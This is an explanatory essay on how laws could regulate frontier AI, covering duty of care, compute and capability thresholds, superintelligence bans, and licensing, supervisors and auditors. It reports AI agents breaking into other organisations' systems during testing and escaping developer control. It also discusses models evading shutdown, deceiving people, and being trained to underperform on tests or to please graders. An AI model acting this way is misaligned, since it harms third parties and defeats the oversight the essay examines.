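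### A duty of care

A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Courts have long enforced this duty after accidents through negligence law. When a legislature writes the duty into a statute and has a regulator enforce it, the regulator can act before anyone gets hurt. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, for example, employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Inspectors can stop dangerous work, and an employer in court must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

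In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $5 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 0.3% to 0.2%. The testing would prevent an expected loss of 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million, so skipping it would be careless. If the testing cut the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, it would prevent an expected loss of $1 million, and the developer could reasonably skip it. For a new frontier model, two honest experts might well disagree by more than a factor of ten about how much the testing would cut the chance of an accident.

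A duty of care has the advantage of covering dangers that nobody listed. It would apply to the company with the unattended agents whether or not its safety framework mentioned them. The company also could not excuse itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless. In a 1932 case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm, Hand's court held the owners responsible for not having working radios, even though few tugs carried them.

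California considered such a duty for frontier AI in SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) contrasts SB 1047's obligation to prevent misuse with SB 53's emphasis on transparency. SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), still state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". New York's Act includes almost the same sentence. Findings explain why a legislature acted but do not bind anyone, so under these two laws due care remains an ethical commitment.

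Older standards may fill some of the gaps. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, and the title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Legislators wrote both in general terms long before frontier AI existed. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI could reasonably reply that nobody had told it how secure a test environment must be. A court may take years to decide that, and other developers will have to guess in the meantime.

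### Lawyers, box-ticking and modest promises

Critics say vague standards favour companies with large legal teams. A rich developer can commission expert opinions, negotiate with the regulator and afford to lose a case, while a start-up given the same vague instruction may abandon a harmless product. This objection is strong against a broad duty of care on every business that uses AI, but much weaker against a duty that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the main duties in California and New York do. Regulators can also make a vague standard less uncertain by publishing examples of conduct they will accept. Detailed rules can favour large firms too, because those firms can lobby over the wording and spread the cost of a compliance department over more sales.

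Precise rules encourage box-ticking. If the law requires a particular test, a company has a reason to run that test as cheaply as possible and no reason to run a better one. It may even train the model to pass. The usual remedy is to add a general duty, so that a company that passes the test but ignores an obvious danger is still in breach. Some box-ticking is harmless, though. For example, meeting a 72-hour deadline requires no judgment, and an official can immediately see whether a company has done so.

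Laws like SB 53 that hold developers to their own plans can encourage them to promise less. Suppose one developer promises ten safety tests and carries out nine, while another promises three and carries out three. Only the first has broken SB 53, although it ran three times as many tests. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It blamed competition rather than the law, but the law gives companies another reason to delete promises they might have to break.

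Defenders of SB 53 can answer that the plans are public, so customers, journalists and investors can see which company promises least, and that a weak plan a company must follow is better than an ambitious one it can ignore. Both points seem right, but embarrassment did not stop companies from weakening their voluntary frameworks earlier, and it is unlikely to stop them now. It would be better for the law to set a minimum for every plan, with rules for matters such as incident reports and security, and a duty of care for whatever the plan leaves out. New York's office may be able to set some of that minimum through regulations, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53.

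## How can a law define superintelligence?

California's and New York's laws regulate frontier models but do not forbid any of them. A ban would depend much more on precise definitions. If the threshold in California's SB 53 is slightly too low, a company publishes an unnecessary report. A mistake in a ban's definition could send an engineer to prison for building a harmless chatbot, or leave a dangerous system legal. Superintelligence is usually defined as AI that surpasses humans at most or all cognitive tasks. That is clear enough for news reports, but a prosecutor would have to show which humans the system surpasses, at which tasks, and at how many.

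The definition also has to let a developer know, ideally before training starts, whether a planned model would be illegal, and let an inspector check while the model can still be stopped. Legislators have four main ways to define superintelligence. They can count the computation used to train a model, measure what it can do, describe the disaster they fear, or list traits they regard as warnings. Most recent bills combine these methods.

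### Counting the computation

A *compute threshold* triggers legal rules based on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, ten times as many. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a federal bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more.

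Anyone who knows two facts about a model can roughly estimate its training computation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. Here is the calculation for two models whose developers published the figures.

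| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Llama is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. DeepSeek-V3 is below both, yet it matched or beat Llama on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. It did so with less than a tenth of the computation, partly because it uses only a small share of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

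Tricks like this accumulate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations to reach today will take about 6 × 10^24 in 32 months, which is under both thresholds. A fixed threshold also still covers old models that are no longer a concern.

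Training that comes after the first stage weakens the measure further. Developers now take a model that has learned to predict text and put it through *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. DeepSeek did this to V3 to produce R1-Zero, whose score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% during the training. DeepSeek later put the cost at about $202,000, against $5.6 million for V3. California's law counts later training towards its threshold, but that barely helps when so little extra computation can change a model so much. A company can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running several hundred copies together, neither of which is training.

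A developer knows roughly how much computation a system will use before training begins. An inspector can check the figure against chips and electricity bills, and a model cannot hide it by deliberately underperforming on tests. This makes a compute threshold a decent way to decide who should be examined, though it is a poor way to decide what should be banned. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* quotes a model bill that used compute for the first purpose. Systems below 10^24 operations would "initially" count as low-concern, and the higher tiers depended on the chance that a system would acquire dangerous capabilities. Under Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, from 2025, as Congress Docket summarises it, a threshold of 10^26 operations would bring a system into a federal testing programme, while superintelligence is defined separately by its traits. The bill's text on Congress.wiki would forbid developers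 to deploy a system covered by the programme without complying, with a fine of at least $1 million a day.

### Measuring what a model can do

A ban based on a system's abilities seems more sensible than one based on how much computing power it uses, but small differences in the ban's wording matter a lot.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| The US sponsors' first summary, 3 September 2026 | AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone can easily modify to do so |
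| The US bill, 23 September 2026 | AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks |
| A proposed international agreement, 2025 | AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks |

The first version comes from Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the third comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In a hypothetical test with invented scores, an inspector gives a model 100 tasks and compares its results with those of three kinds of people.

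| The model's opponent | Tasks the model wins | Banned if the law says "most"? | Banned if the law says "all"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 95 | Yes | No |
| A professional in the relevant field | 70 | Yes | No |
| The best person in the world | 30 | No | No |

If a law defines superintelligence as beating humans at "most" tasks, it has to specify which humans. Changing the wording to "all" tasks would let a company stay legal by leaving its model bad at one, so the law would hardly ever apply. (The phrase comes from the introduction to the proposed agreement, where it only explains the term.) The choice of tasks matters as much. If the inspector adds 50 tasks that need a body, such as folding laundry, the model might no longer beat humans at more than half the list, even though it is just as dangerous. The law also has to set how much time and money each side may spend, since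 a model that solves a problem with $10,000 of computing may have beaten a human on ability but not on cost.

Another weakness of tests is that companies under a ban would want their models to score just below the limit, and could train them to answer the expected questions wrongly. That is why the sponsors' first summary included systems that someone can "easily" modify to show the banned abilities. This would also catch a model that has the abilities but normally refuses to use them. But a court would need to know what "easily" means. The law could define it with a budget, such as what a skilled team could do in a month with $1 million.

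A ban on *developing* superintelligence also can't rely on testing the finished model, because by then the developer would already have broken the law. Developers can avoid this by testing during training and stopping early. If the limit is 50 tasks out of 100, and models gain up to ten tasks between tests, then training has to stop at 40. The developer gives up some ability that would have been legal, and the method relies on progress being fairly smooth.

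### Banning a disaster

Why not just ban whatever could wipe out humanity? Campaigners have proposed definitions along these lines, and they have the attraction of naming what people are afraid of. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay from September 2025, explains why they would make bad law. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as a person across the board.)

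If a law defines superintelligence only by its result, nobody can establish a breach until that result has happened, and after an extinction there is no one left to prosecute. Courts routinely apply vague terms, and society survives when they sometimes confuse murder with manslaughter, but it might not survive a mistake about superintelligence. Vague terms also help companies with good lawyers. The essay compares these companies to multinationals that legally avoid most of their tax, and says a ban must not be "80% avoided".

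The essay proposes banning the things that make a catastrophe possible, and specifying them as precisely as arms control does. It cites the thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. It suggests, purely as illustrations, that the equivalents for AI might be a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. A developer whose system crossed such a threshold would be liable regardless of the developer's intent, as with exporting restricted software without a licence.

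This is partly convincing, but the nuclear comparison is too favorable. Inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures to decide how closely to watch a country's stocks, and the missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement on exports. More importantly, 8 kg of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970, and anyone with the right instruments can weigh it, whereas no instrument can measure "systematic deception".

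The argument is also weaker against a definition based on the *capacity* to cause a disaster, such as the second half of the definition in the Sanders–Casar bill. A system can have that capacity without using it, so an inspector could in principle apply the definition before a disaster happens. But nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. The inspector would have to test for smaller abilities that the system would need first, such as breaking into computers or evading shutdown, which turns the definition into a list of warning traits.

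### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. They presented it partly as a way to enforce what companies had already promised. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites Meta's statement that it would "stop development" and OpenAI's that it would "halt further development" if they could not make their technology safe, as well as a similar promise Anthropic made in 2023.

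Stan reports that a system counts as superintelligence if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform, and nobody can directly test for the second. The first summary had defined disempowerment to include "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", and "undermining" could have covered a good deal of ordinary disinformation.

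Besides superintelligence itself, the bill would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI for What Tomorrow's AI Might Do*, an article by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. When announcing the bill, its sponsors also gave "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of an ability it would forbid.

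No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any one of these traits, even inside a company. The ban on possession covers a university that has downloaded such a model, and the ban on funding covers an investor who has no access to one.

The pause would immediately stop work on advanced systems, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 operations. Work could resume once a new federal department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A developer would then have to get a charter from the department, submit a plan before building a system, and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The pause could last a long time, since New York took most of a year to hire one person, and staffing the department would also depend on Congress providing the money.

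Under the bill, people could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

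### Would it ban today's models?

Schlangen's main complaint is that the bill would outlaw AI that people are already using. The sponsors themselves said in a September press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get past restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list. People could dispute whether a model "greatly" accelerates research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. But as Schlangen points out, the clause also covers a system that can "automate" research, without qualifying that word.

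If the other clauses are as broad as Roll Call's summary of them, they would cover even more systems. A poker program that bluffs can deceive humans, and a spam filter that retrains itself every night modifies its own functions. The pause has a minimum size of 10^25 operations, but the ban on warning traits apparently has no minimum. A court would probably refuse to jail anyone over a spam filter, since the trait is supposed to be one that could lead to superintelligence. But a jury would still have to decide which traits could lead to a technology that no one has built.

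Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. American law generally treats people as reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignore it. Under the bill, a researcher might commit a crime by going ahead with a new model despite knowing that it could deceive people, as most recent models sometimes do.

The US Constitution also requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court said it did not generally object to laws that ask whether someone's actual conduct created a substantial risk. By that reasoning, a clause about what an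 actual model can do has a fair chance of surviving. The phrase "could lead to" is more vulnerable, especially if a court read the six traits as examples rather than a complete list.

Casar, a supporter of the bill, told reporters that it would not pause all AI, and he praised medical breakthroughs. He is right about the pause, since a developer could still train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, but this does not answer the complaint that the traits are vague. He also said that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* addresses the vagueness directly. It attributes to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, the argument that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent,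 it may be too late.

Yampolskiy is right about both, but the comparison with other laws is stronger for regulation than for prison sentences. Experts interpret vague terms in medicine and aviation every day, and a company that misreads one usually faces a fine or a recall at worst. If the state is going to imprison someone for 20 years, it should be able to say beforehand what is forbidden.

The sponsors could answer more bluntly that they do want to stop some of today's models. Casar said in September that there were already AI models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and that Congress should ban them immediately. After the break-in at Hugging Face, this is a reasonable position. But in that case, the sponsors should tell voters and legislators that their "superintelligence" bill would ban much of current frontier AI. Even some allies hesitated. The head of the Alliance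 for Secure AI, a campaign group, said the sponsors deserved credit but that he wanted "a more measured approach".

A drafter could make most of the list enforceable by attaching a test to each trait. For weapons, the department could recruit 100 biology students, give 50 of them the model and the other 50 only a search engine, and set them a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. If 12 of the first group succeed and only four of the second, the success rate is three times as high with the model, and the law could specify in advance how large an increase is too much. A real trial would need more people, because a difference that size could easily be luck in groups this small. Evading shutdown is simpler to test, because an inspector can issue the shutdown command 1,000 times and count the failures. For deception, the law would need an exception like the one in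 SB 53, which leaves out deception in a test designed to provoke it. Otherwise, the companies that test most thoroughly for deception would be the first to break the law.

Automating AI research is the hardest trait to define, and Casar now wants to address it first. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" against *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds even better AI. Asked how that would work, he pointed to the September bill. According to Schlangen, the term appears there once, without a definition.

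### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026, five days after Sanders and Casar's announcement. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The ban on operation covers a company that runs a system somebody else built, as the American bill's ban on possession does, but the quoted wording doesn't define superintelligence.

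The procedure Sobel used helps explain this omission. The Ten Minute Rule lets an MP without a government post make a short speech in favour of a new law. MPs often use it to draw attention to a subject, and such a bill can start as little more than a title. Sobel's bill did draw attention. More than 70 MPs and peers from several parties, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Andy Burnham on 11 September asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

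The second reading, when MPs first debate and vote on a bill's main principles, was set for Friday 13 November. There seems to have been no news coverage of a debate or vote that day. It would be normal for neither to have happened, because bills of this kind are considered last on Fridays and a single MP can stop one that has not been debated by shouting "object". Without the government's support, the bill has little chance of becoming law.

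If ministers changed their minds, they would face the same choices as Sanders and Casar. The government already has the AI Security Institute, whose staff test frontier models, so Parliament could define superintelligence using tests that the Institute publishes. An Act could also start with a lower penalty than prison and a narrower list than the American six.

### Limits based on perplexity

Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would require a way to measure the gap. They suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

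To measure it, one gives a model a text it has not seen and records how much probability it gave to each word that actually came next. Suppose that for three words in a row the probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiply them to get 1/64, take the cube root (because there are three words), which is 1/4, and turn it upside down. The perplexity is 4. The model was as unsure, on average, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. For a text of *N* words, the formula is

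perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. A perfect predictor would score 1, and lower is better.

A law could define superintelligence using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. To predict the last line of a proof or the name of the murderer in a mystery novel, a model has to understand something of what came before, and models with lower perplexity have generally been more capable. Perplexity is inexpensive to measure, and it improves smoothly as developers add computation, so they can forecast it from small experiments before they start an expensive training run. It also reflects better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. If DeepSeek trained a model to predict text equally well with a tenth of the computation, the model would have the same perplexity but could fall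 below a compute threshold.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The DeepSeek models illustrate the first of these. R1-Zero was trained from V3, so a limit on the base model's perplexity would have treated the two alike, although R1-Zero was more than four times as good at competition mathematics. A company that had reached the limit would naturally spend its money on the later training that the limit ignores. This could make things worse, since reinforcement learning can teach a model to please whoever is grading it. A company could also game the limit by making its model look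 worse than it is. It could make the model slightly underconfident in its predictions, or leave some of the kinds of text used in the test out of the training data, without much reducing the model's ability in chemistry.

A model's perplexity also depends on the text it is tested on. It will be lower on legal boilerplate than on poetry, and the score per token changes with how the developer splits text into tokens. Companies would have to agree on a common text and unit, and keep the text out of everyone's training data.

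If the aim is to limit how far AI exceeds humans, the most awkward problem with perplexity is that human performance doesn't provide a useful threshold. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models of the time. By this measure, AI became superhuman years ago, when it could barely do arithmetic. Someone would therefore have to decide by other means which perplexity is dangerous, which brings back all the difficulties of measuring ability.

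Kaplan's objections seem right, even though he works for a competitor, Anthropic, which might prefer a measure that suits its own models. Perplexity would be a reasonable second trigger alongside a compute threshold, since it catches some models that the threshold misses, but it would be a mistake for a law to define superintelligence by it.

### Two systems, four tests

On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose frontier model. Evo 2, by contrast, was built to help biologists read and design DNA. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, released it with partners in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, so the formula gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

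| Method | GPT-6 Astra | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation (10^25) | Almost certainly covered | Not covered |
| Measured capability (beats humans at most tasks) | Depends on the tasks and the humans | Not covered |
| Feared outcome (able to destroy or disempower humanity) | No one can test this directly | Very unlikely to be covered, since it cannot plan or act |
| Warning traits | Covered, if the sponsors are right about current models | Possibly covered, as an aid to designing biological weapons |

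Whether a ban covers Astra could depend on whether the law applies to systems that match human performance or only to those that exceed it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra matches human ability, and the sponsors' summary from that same day would have banned it. The bill they introduced three weeks later requires a system to *exceed* human performance, so Astra might be legal. Brockman's remark was not a measurement, and he had a product to sell. Under a ban, he would be much more careful about such remarks, because a prosecutor could quote them to show that OpenAI knew the risk.

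Evo 2, which cannot hold a conversation, comfortably passes the first three tests, but the fourth is harder. Researchers have used Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria, and the sponsors' press release cites the creation of new viruses with AI as a sign that someone could use AI to make bioweapons. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. This should make it less useful for that purpose, though a user with the right data could restore some of that knowledge. Determining whether Evo 2 "uplifts" weapons design would require a laboratory trial, and the answer might change with each new version.

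No single threshold would work for both systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, used two. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23, a thousand times lower, if the models were trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 used about 20 times the lower figure. Because the order required only reports, including a harmless model imposed little burden. A ban could similarly use low thresholds to decide which systems an inspector must examine, and then use published tests on a few named traits to decide which of those are illegal. Astra would get a long examination and Evo 2 a short one about viruses, and each developer would know the pass mark before it started training.

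## Who should have the power to enforce the rules?

Whoever employs the inspectors who would run those tests needs legal powers, access to what the companies know, and enough independence to confront wealthy, politically influential firms. There are four main candidates.

| Who enforces | Powers | Information | Independence | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and attorneys general | Penalties, damages and orders to stop | Can demand documents, but usually only after suspecting a breach | Judges are independent; many attorneys general have to win elections | They arrive after the harm |
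| Existing sector regulators | Can keep an AI product out of their own sector | Know the hospital or bank well and the model poorly | Varies by regulator | Nobody is responsible for the model itself |
| A new AI agency | Whatever the legislature grants, perhaps including a veto on training | Could station inspectors inside companies | Depends on who funds it and appoints its head | Too few staff, or staff too close to the industry |
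| Licensed private auditors | Usually only to report | Full access, if the law requires it | Weak if the company chooses and pays them | They go easy on a client |

### Courts and existing regulators

An *attorney general*, the chief legal officer of a US state or of the federal government, can sue under existing laws, as California did after the attack on Hugging Face. The company then has to hand over emails and logs, and a judge whose salary does not depend on the result decides the case. But litigation is slow. Researchers had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, but 46 states did not settle with the largest tobacco companies until 1998, for more than $200 billion. A court can order a company to stop before anyone gets hurt, but only if somebody finds out in time what the company is doing.

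Sector regulators can act earlier. A medicines regulator can refuse a diagnostic tool built on a frontier model, and a bank supervisor can tell a bank to stop using the model for loans. They understand the harm a mistake would do in their own field, but they cannot tell the developer to stop training the model. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's systems were not part of a medical device, a car or a loan, so it is hard to say which sector regulator should have been watching them.

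Britain has mostly relied on existing regulators since 2023, when a white paper asked them to apply shared principles in their own fields. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a single AI regulator instead. People whose rental applications were rejected by software would then know where to complain. But the new body would also have to learn about housing, policing and medicine, or argue with the regulators that already know those fields. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman had proposed a regulator for only the most advanced AI. That seems better for frontier models, because it fills the gap in oversight without moving work that existing bodies can already do.

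### How a licence would work

A licensing regime requires a company to get official approval before it acts. The United States licenses new drugs and nuclear reactors this way, and a regime for frontier models could follow the same stages. The last column of the table is invented.

| Stage | New drug | Nuclear reactor | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Company submits laboratory and animal results | Company submits the design and the site | Company submits its training plan, security measures and tests |
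| First approval | Human trials can begin after 30 days unless the regulator objects | Permit to build | Permit to train, with set points at which to stop and test |
| Inspection | Officials check trial data and factories | Inspectors work at the plant | Inspectors work at the company |
| Final approval | Permission to sell for named uses | Licence to operate, for up to 40 years | Permission to release, perhaps only on the company's own servers |
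| Withdrawal | Regulator revokes approval | Regulator orders a shutdown | Regulator restricts the model, then suspends it, then revokes the permit |

The law has to settle what happens if the regulator doesn't answer an application. Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept asking for more evidence, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress changed the law in 1962 so that a drug needed positive approval. An AI licence should also require positive approval, or companies could get dangerous models through by sending the agency more paperwork than it can review in time. But then an understaffed agency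 could hold up a whole industry, so the law would also need deadlines that the agency has the money to meet.

Drug approval is a poor model for AI regulation in other ways. A trial on a few thousand people is a decent guide to what a drug will do to millions because every pill contains the same molecule, but an AI model gets a different question from every user, and its developer may change it every month. A drug trial also mostly endangers the volunteers, whereas OpenAI's models harmed another company during testing, so a licence that began at release would have come too late.

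Nuclear licensing fits better here, because a plant's owner needs permission before building anything. Its history is also a warning against giving the licensing to a department that promotes the industry. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted private nuclear power and policed its safety. Critics complained that it put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs. The main bill now before Congress would put AI oversight in the Department of Commerce, which exists to help American business grow.

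However, a model's behavior is much harder to predict than a reactor's, and a model can be copied. An agency could revoke a model's permit and make the company switch off its own copies, but it could not reach the copies on other people's computers. Nuclear licensing may also show the harm excessive caution can do. US regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High building costs and weak demand were major reasons, but Americans continued to breathe pollution from coal during those years.

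### A supervisor who can stop a project

Inspectors based inside a company need someone with the authority to act on what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who will have the same access as an employee. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare Anthropic's plan with bank supervision, which the plan cites as a model, and find that it lacks three features of that system. Banks do not pay their supervisors. Supervisors escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and everyone knows the next step in advance. As a last step, supervisors can take action, such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

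One proposal would give each laboratory a supervisor with the power to stop any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a stated amount of computation, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting autonomous agents work outside a sealed test environment. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The proposed test of independence is "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them.

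The company with several hundred unattended agents would have needed this supervisor's permission before the month began, because it was about to let its agents act on other people's computers. The supervisor could have asked who was monitoring the agents at night and refused permission until someone was doing so.

A supervisor that has the power to stop a company may still not use it. The Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, expressed concern about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers over the bank, but never the strongest. In 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Supervisors probably hesitate because closing a large bank can start the panic they are trying to prevent. An AI supervisor would have the same problem once hospitals and ministries depended on a model, which is another reason for its strongest powers to apply before release. Rosenbacke and colleagues also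 propose recording and reviewing the supervisor's decisions *not* to act. They suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, and a fast right of appeal for the company.

The comparison with banks fails in two ways. A national supervisor has no authority over a laboratory abroad, as the comparison's proponents acknowledge. And while a central bank can lend to a failing bank on a Sunday night, there is no similar remedy for a model that has escaped its developer's control. Recognising a problem quickly is also difficult. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. An outsider would presumably have taken at least as long.

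The paper suggests starting with contracts between laboratories and supervisors, because these don't have to wait for a legislature. It concedes that a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw, and that lasting oversight needs a statute. Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, so they have a stake in the answer. But their case for outside funding and a real power to stop work doesn't depend on those tools, and the history supports it.

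### Licensing the auditors instead

A government could also license the people who check the models rather than the models themselves. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would do this. It would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each developer would have to retain an "independent verification organization" to assess whether the developer was managing catastrophic risk adequately, including the risk from models it uses only internally.

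To get a licence, an auditor would submit a plan that sets out its tests, its staff's qualifications and how its methods would keep pace with the technology. A new under secretary of commerce would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the auditor was independent of the AI industry. The auditor could then demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not tone down the report first.

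The auditor would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, it lost its independence, or a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In the last case, it could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives the auditor a strong reason to report problems early and in writing.

The developer would still choose its auditor. Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts, and neither firm survived the accounting scandal that followed. For the separate annual audit of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result. But an auditor known for being harsh can still lose the next contract. It would be better for the agency to assign auditors and pay them from a fund to which every developer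 contributes. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar fund for their supervisors.

The bill's definition of acceptable risk is more troubling. A developer passes if its model's expected benefits outweigh the expected harm from catastrophes. Suppose an auditor expects a model to produce $200 billion in benefits and sees a 5% chance of an accident that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes, although few voters would accept that risk. The bill would leave this judgment about public safety to a private firm whose client wants the model to pass.

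Private auditors can pay more than a government and hire faster, so they suit technical work such as testing a model's ability to help with a weapon. A public official should decide whether the result is acceptable.

### Thirty-six people

The European Union's AI Office is the most developed public body for supervising frontier models. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the Office gained its powers to demand access to models and fine their developers on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By then, Anthropic alone had entered computing deals worth up to an estimated $517 billion.

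After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found four cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Checking this single batch from one company by hand, at ten minutes a transcript, would have taken the 36 Europeans 23,500 hours, or about four months with everyone working on nothing else. They would use software, as Anthropic presumably did, but they would need engineers to write it and some way to know what it had missed.

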